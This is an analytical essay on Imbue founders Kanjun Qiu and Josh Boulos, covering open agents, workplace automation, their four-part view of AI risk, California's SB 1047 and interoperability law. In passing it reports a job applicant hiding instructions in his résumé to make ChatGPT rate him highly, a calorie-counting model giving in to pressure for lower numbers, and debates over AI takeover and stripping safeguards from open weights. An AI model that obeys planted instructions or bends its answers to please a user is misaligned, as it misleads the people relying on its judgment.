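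Most people also don't want to modify software. Even Litt, a self-described nerd, said he rarely wants to. He thinks people need only the option, and someone nearby who can help. Bonnie Nardi, who studied how offices use spreadsheets, found that an office usually has someone who is good at Excel and does the hard parts for everyone else. Qiu agreed that such experts would probably still matter with AI. She also said Sculptor's suggestions had taught some users basic security.

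Qiu sees the ability to modify software as a means to an end. She told Litt that Imbue cares about it because "it's a question of control", so an app that nobody edits would be fine if it did not manipulate anyone. Her essay argues that platforms have to treat people better once people can switch to tools of their own. If so, a minority could help everyone else by switching, as long as there were enough of them for a platform to notice.

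So far, Bouncer and latchkey have reached far fewer people than Muse, Meta's personal agent. Bouncer had 10,000 users on Chrome in late November 2026, with an average rating of 4.5 from 55 reviews. *latchkey* (Urban, September 2026), a package listing, shows about 11,000 downloads a month, some of which may be repeat or automated installations. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg saying that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. OpenAI's Dots had only just opened more widely. The comparison is imperfect because Bouncer filters one website while Muse is a general assistant, and some people who set up accounts may not use them. Still, the gap is about a thousandfold, which suggests how much an established company gains from ease of use and an existing audience.

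Even people who choose Imbue's tools often rent the most important part, the AI model. The company's mngr is a free program for running many agents at once, on the user's computer or elsewhere. It had 263 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub about two months after its creation, according to SourcePulse's *mngr* page. Announcing it on Product Hunt, Qiu wrote that "open agents must win over closed platforms for humans to live freely". In the same post, she said that Imbue itself runs hundreds of Claude Code sessions in parallel. Those sessions use Claude, which is a closed model.

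Imbue's *Usefully run hundreds of Claudes in parallel with mngr* calls it "crazy" to build on software that isn't open source, but a footnote makes an exception for language models because the open ones are "not quite there yet". Users of mngr can switch from Claude to OpenAI's Codex by changing one word in a command. Being able to leave either supplier is useful, but users still need one of them for the best results.

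The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leading labs' public models. How much this gap matters depends on the job. A small open model is good enough to sort posts, so Bouncer's users can own the whole filter. For difficult programming, the gap can determine whether an agent finishes the task.

The gap could also widen. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, predicted in early 2026 that the labs would begin delaying outside developers' access to their best models, partly to make copying harder and partly to favour more profitable uses. Independent agents would then run on older models than the labs' own agents. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, asks who will pay for open models at all. Volunteers can donate their labour to open-source code, but training a model also takes a lot of hardware and energy. And if open models learn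 partly from the output of closed ones, as some people claim, they depend on the closed labs' spending.

### Automating one's own job

Qiu applies the same thinking to work. A company that makes AI tools can design them for the buyer, usually an employer who wants to cut staff, or for the workers who will use them. She said on the August 2025 podcast that a chief executive who expects to replace people will measure what they do and automate it, while one who expects the tool to teach people will give it to them and let them automate the dull parts of their own jobs. She calls the second approach bottom-up automation and thinks it makes workers more valuable. She tries to do it herself with small scripts and agents.

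An employer can still dismiss someone who has automated most of their own job, and Qiu said she was "still confused about the dynamics exactly". She thinks the outcome may depend on whether people or AI systems are better at spotting opportunities. Employers gain more by making their workers more able if people are better at this, but replacing the workers may pay better if AI systems are.

The evidence so far suggests that the two kinds of use have different effects. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied American payroll records and found that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work. This fits Qiu's distinction, but it does not show that toolmakers can choose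 the outcome, because some occupations may be easier to automate whatever tools their workers have.

Call centres are a harder case for her. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) puts employment 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. Employment fell as chatbots spread, but that does not prove chatbots caused the decline. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Call-centre staff rarely choose the software they work with, and a tool built for them is of little use if their employer buys a different one.

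## Her view of AI risk and of what the law should do

Qiu thinks the main dangers of AI are all transfers of power. For example, call-centre staff who cannot choose their own software have lost some power to whoever chooses it. On Imbue's podcast in August 2025, she sorted these dangers into four kinds by how they work, which she finds helps her think of solutions.

| Kind of risk | How it works | Example | Remedy |
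|---|---|---|---|
| Power for bad actors | AI gives new abilities to people, governments or AI systems that would use them to do harm | Terrorists make a virus | Keep the abilities from them, and make attacks less damaging |
| Power passing from labour to capital | Machines take over wage work, so people who live on wages lose income and then political influence | A worker's laptop becomes more useful than the worker, and the company owns the laptop | Tools that make workers more able; in the long run, people own machines that earn them an income |
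| Falling resistibility | Automated systems make decisions that people can neither see into nor refuse | Social media feeds | Systems that people can understand and change |
| Psychological harm | People without power come to think of themselves as less capable | Graduates who start work in a recession | Tools that teach their users |

### Bad actors of every kind

Qiu groups AI takeover, terrorism and authoritarian government because in each case someone or something with harmful aims gains abilities it lacked before. Society can try to prevent this, for instance through safety research or "know your customer" rules, which make suppliers check who is buying. It can also make attacks less damaging, and for this Qiu suggests a universal antiviral drug or closer monitoring of how people make biological materials. The antiviral best supports her grouping, since it would protect people whether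 a sect, a state or an AI system had released the virus.

The grouping is less helpful for prevention. An identity check may stop a terrorist, but a government can exempt itself from the check, and an AI system that a lab has just trained is already inside the lab. Developers can also influence what an AI system tries to do, which they cannot do with a terrorist or a dictator. Much safety research is about how to do this, so it does more than keep power from bad actors.

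### Work, resistance and self-confidence

Qiu worries about work partly for political reasons. She argues that governments treat people well partly because they need their taxes, and that states dependent on oil and gas revenue, such as Russia and the UAE, have less reason to. A state that depended on income from AI might also have less reason to treat its people well. Norway is a counterexample, although it was already a democracy when it found its oil.

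In the long term, Qiu thinks everyone should own something that produces an income, much as a small business owner does. She calls this the only stable outcome but says she is not sure how to reach it. Meanwhile, she hopes tools that keep workers useful will slow the change enough for the law to adapt.

She credits Boulos with the idea of resistibility, the degree to which people can refuse or push back against a law or an automated system that does not serve them. She considers resistibility fairly high in the United States, where the civil rights movement broke unjust laws and got them changed, and very low in China because of state surveillance. She expects AI agents to lower it, since many will belong to other people. These agents might phone people constantly, or talk them into giving up data that the owners can resell.

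Resistibility is not always good, because it helps people evade taxes. Qiu's remedies for bad actors could reduce it, since they involve more checks and monitoring. She could fairly reply that monitoring laboratories is very different from monitoring citizens. Identity checks on everyone who uses a powerful AI model would be harder to defend, because people ask these models about private matters such as their health and marriages.

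Boulos calls the fourth risk "psychic damage". As evidence, Qiu cites a study by the economist Lisa Kahn, saying that people who finish college in a recession earn less for the rest of their lives than those who graduate a year or two later. Kahn's study, published in 2010, used data on white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. For each extra percentage point of unemployment when they graduated, they earned 6 to 7 per cent less at first, and still about 2.5 per cent less after 15 years.

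Qiu is right that the loss lasts, but Kahn covered only about the first two decades of a career. Kahn measured wages and occupations, not confidence, and the men may have earned less simply because they started in worse jobs and learned less there. The study therefore supports Qiu's point about economic harm much better than her point about psychological harm.

### What makes an agent trustworthy

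At Imbue's April 2026 event, Qiu said that people need agents that "fully serve our interests, not the interests of others". In Masters of Scale's *The future of AI is human centered*, she describes a good future as one where "the human is in the driver's seat". For her, a trustworthy agent is above all a loyal one, and owning and understanding the agent are ways to ensure its loyalty.

As an everyday example, Boulos said on the August 2025 podcast that he photographs his meals, asks a language model to count the calories, and then presses it for a lower number. The model is sometimes wildly wrong, but this only irritates him because he decides what to eat, and he would feel very differently if the model made that decision.

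An agent's loyalty protects only its owner. An agent can be perfectly loyal and still pester strangers on its owner's orders or help its owner plan an attack. Qiu partly recognised this when she said that systems under people's control should ideally not affect others too much. But an agent that applies for jobs or negotiates a price is bound to affect others. Her account of trust needs to include duties towards those people, which would probably have to come from law.

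### People in control, or systems out of control

Boulos, not Qiu, said the AI safety community had done "a great disservice" by talking so much about runaway systems, which he called an "incredibly low probability event". In his view, nobody spends millions of dollars on a system and then lets it go. People build it for a purpose, such as selling more advertising, and its autonomy means only that the owner has delegated a job. He pointed out that AI systems were already choosing targets in Middle Eastern wars, and that people did not call this AI running amok because humans had built the systems to do it.

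Qiu's view is harder to classify. She agreed with Boulos that managers can delegate their power to a system, but she also lists AI takeover as a risk and considers the social media feed already out of control.

A system may not do what its owner intends. In the Decoder interview that Imbue transcribed, host Hayden Field brought up a recruiting tool that Amazon had trained on ten years of résumés. The tool learned to favor men and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Qiu replied that nobody at Amazon had intended this, but they "couldn't see it very well". Amazon scrapped the tool, but safety researchers worry about systems that would be harder for their owners to get rid of.

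Those researchers were also worried about more than runaway machines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of a California safety bill, quotes an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They listed entrenched inequality and manipulation alongside loss of control, and warned that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. David Duvenaud, whose views feature in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026), studies "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence bit by bit as they hand more over to AI. This can happen without a villain or a rebellious machine, and it is very close to Qiu's second and third kinds of risk.

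Boulos gave no evidence for his estimate. He also said that nobody knows how a runaway system would behave, so it is hard to be sure that one is so unlikely. More than a year earlier, the open letter had warned that losing control of AI systems could end in human extinction, though its signatories were hopeful that the risks could be "adequately mitigated". Their warning is a reason to take the risk seriously alongside the ones Boulos stressed, though it does not show that such an event is probable.

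### Open models and attackers

Giving more people access to AI also gives access to people who want to do harm. This risk is greatest with open weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check who is using it and cut them off. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Willison (2026) wrote in *Oxide and Friends* that the open-weight model Kimi K3 could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed models. Even when closed models are some months ahead, keeping their weights secret gives defenders only those months to prepare.

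Open models are a problem for Qiu's idea of prevention, because customer checks cannot stop someone who has downloaded a model. They are less of a problem for her idea of resilience, which does not depend on who has the model. Defenders against cyberattacks can use the same open models to look for flaws in their software, and may be able to fix them before anyone attacks. Resilience is much harder against biological weapons, because vaccines take far longer to produce and distribute than software patches, and nobody has invented a universal antiviral. Openness is therefore easier to defend for models that only help with ordinary hacking than for any model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

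### California's SB 1047

In 2024, Imbue backed a bill that would have made developers answer for such dangers. The sponsors' press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), names Imbue among its supporters, along with the startups Magic.dev and Notion. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill. In the June 2024 version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to:

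1. write a safety plan before training, protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down;
2. assess before release whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, and add safeguards;
3. pass an outside audit, from 2028;
4. report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

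Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would also have had to check who their customers were. Qiu recommended this sort of rule a year later.

Open-source advocates objected because developers would also have been responsible for many copies that other people had modified. In the *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), opponents complained that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. A company that publishes its weights cannot honestly promise that. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, said the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make startups more dependent on proprietary systems.

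The committee replied that the shutdown rule applied only to models the developer controlled, so downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, later amendments added protections for open-source models and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The AI Alliance still objected. Notion argued that the bill was "far from banning open-source models", and that small developers could not be expected to ensure the safety of the models they built on.

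Backing the bill mostly fits Qiu's stand on openness. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so Imbue's model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, needed about 8.4 × 10²³ calculations, less than a hundredth of the bill's threshold. The bill would not have prevented anyone from owning an agent built on a model of that size. Its supporters included Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing creative work. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*.

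The two positions conflict only for open models near the frontier. Qiu wants open agents to beat closed platforms, which, for difficult work, may require open models as good as the best closed ones. She told Decoder that people who build technology are responsible for "what we create and what we allow people to do". If she applies that rule to everyone, it puts a heavy burden on anyone who publishes the weights of a very capable model. Her views would be consistent if she wanted openness for agents and ordinary models, with tighter rules for the most dangerous models.

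Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) did not mention open source. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

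California later passed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener says it turns the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers had dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

### Lawless spaces

Newsom's point about critical decisions is close to what Qiu and Boulos have emphasised since. Boulos uses the term "lawless space" for a part of digital life where the protections people have offline do not yet apply. If a stranger stood beside a restaurant table and wrote down the conversation, the diners would have him thrown out. Companies do much the same online, but people hardly notice because they cannot see it. Boulos adds that lawless spaces last partly because they are so lucrative.

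His other examples are about decisions. A lender could keep rewriting its credit rules by experiment, and a person it wrongly refused would never know why. A warehouse system could track a worker's every movement and dock their pay for scratching their nose. Labour law was not written for this, since most of it is based on the assumption that the boss is human.

Qiu made the same argument on Decoder about hiring. One applicant hid instructions in his résumé telling ChatGPT to rate him as exceptionally well qualified. While running her recruiting company, Qiu had seen people try to game black-box systems, and she expects such arms races wherever people have no recourse. A human recruiter will at least hear an appeal. She also thinks AI interviews are unfair because they save the company's time but not the applicant's.

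She wants people to know how these decisions are made and to be able to change the process. Changing it makes sense for a person's own social media feed, but a job applicant who could rewrite an employer's hiring criteria would rewrite them to get the job. Even disclosing the criteria in full would make them easier to game. A right of appeal to a human is more practical, and the European Union already has something like it. Its data protection law lets people contest some important decisions that a machine has made alone, so "lawless" describes the United States better than Europe.

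Qiu has less faith in law than Boulos does. On the August podcast, she described a theory that muskets helped lead to democracy because rulers came to need many ordinary soldiers instead of a few expensive knights. She suspects that technology shapes government in this way. Boulos answered that the law can forbid something even when technology makes it tempting, and Qiu accepted that this counted against her theory. Two months later, she still ended the Decoder interview by saying that people are too quick to think of laws, and that developers can distribute power through what they build.

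### Privacy and access to one's own data

Boulos wants a good privacy law, and regrets that the country did not pass one 10 or 15 years ago, before platforms built their businesses on collecting data. He also warns against acting too soon, because lawmakers who pass the wrong bill may not get another chance. That caution conflicts slightly with Imbue's support for SB 1047, which the committee said was aimed at models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". But the bill would have helped the government learn about those models by making developers test them and report what they found.

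Imbue also campaigns for interoperability law. Boulos's version would forbid platforms from discriminating based on how people access their own data and the services they use. He compares this to a supermarket, which cannot refuse to sell him bananas because he is buying them for Qiu. Such a law would let people decide where their data goes and let startups build alternatives that platforms now block. It would also remove the main obstacle to the social feed Qiu wants, since X could no longer reject a tool just because X didn't make it.

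The proposal has two problems that neither of them discussed at length. Someone's group chats include messages from friends, who may not want an unknown agent to copy their messages. Platforms also block bots partly to keep out spam, and Qiu worries about agents that pester people. A workable law would have to let platforms block abusive behaviour without letting them use abuse as an excuse to block competitors.

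### The Agentic Futures Initiative

In autumn 2025, Imbue became a founding member of the Agentic Futures Initiative, a policy group, alongside Anthropic, Intuit, EdgeRunner AI, Unstructured, Shift5 and Lilt AI. Boulos (2025) announced the initiative in *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents* on 7 November, about a week after its launch. The group aims to bring developers and policymakers together to shape "clear, practical, and forward-looking policy for AI agents."

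As allies, Qiu and Anthropic could easily agree on interoperability, because any company that makes agents benefits when its agents can reach data on other companies' platforms. But Anthropic keeps its best models closed, and the two would probably find it harder to agree on whether users should be able to own the model inside the agent, which matters at least as much to Qiu.
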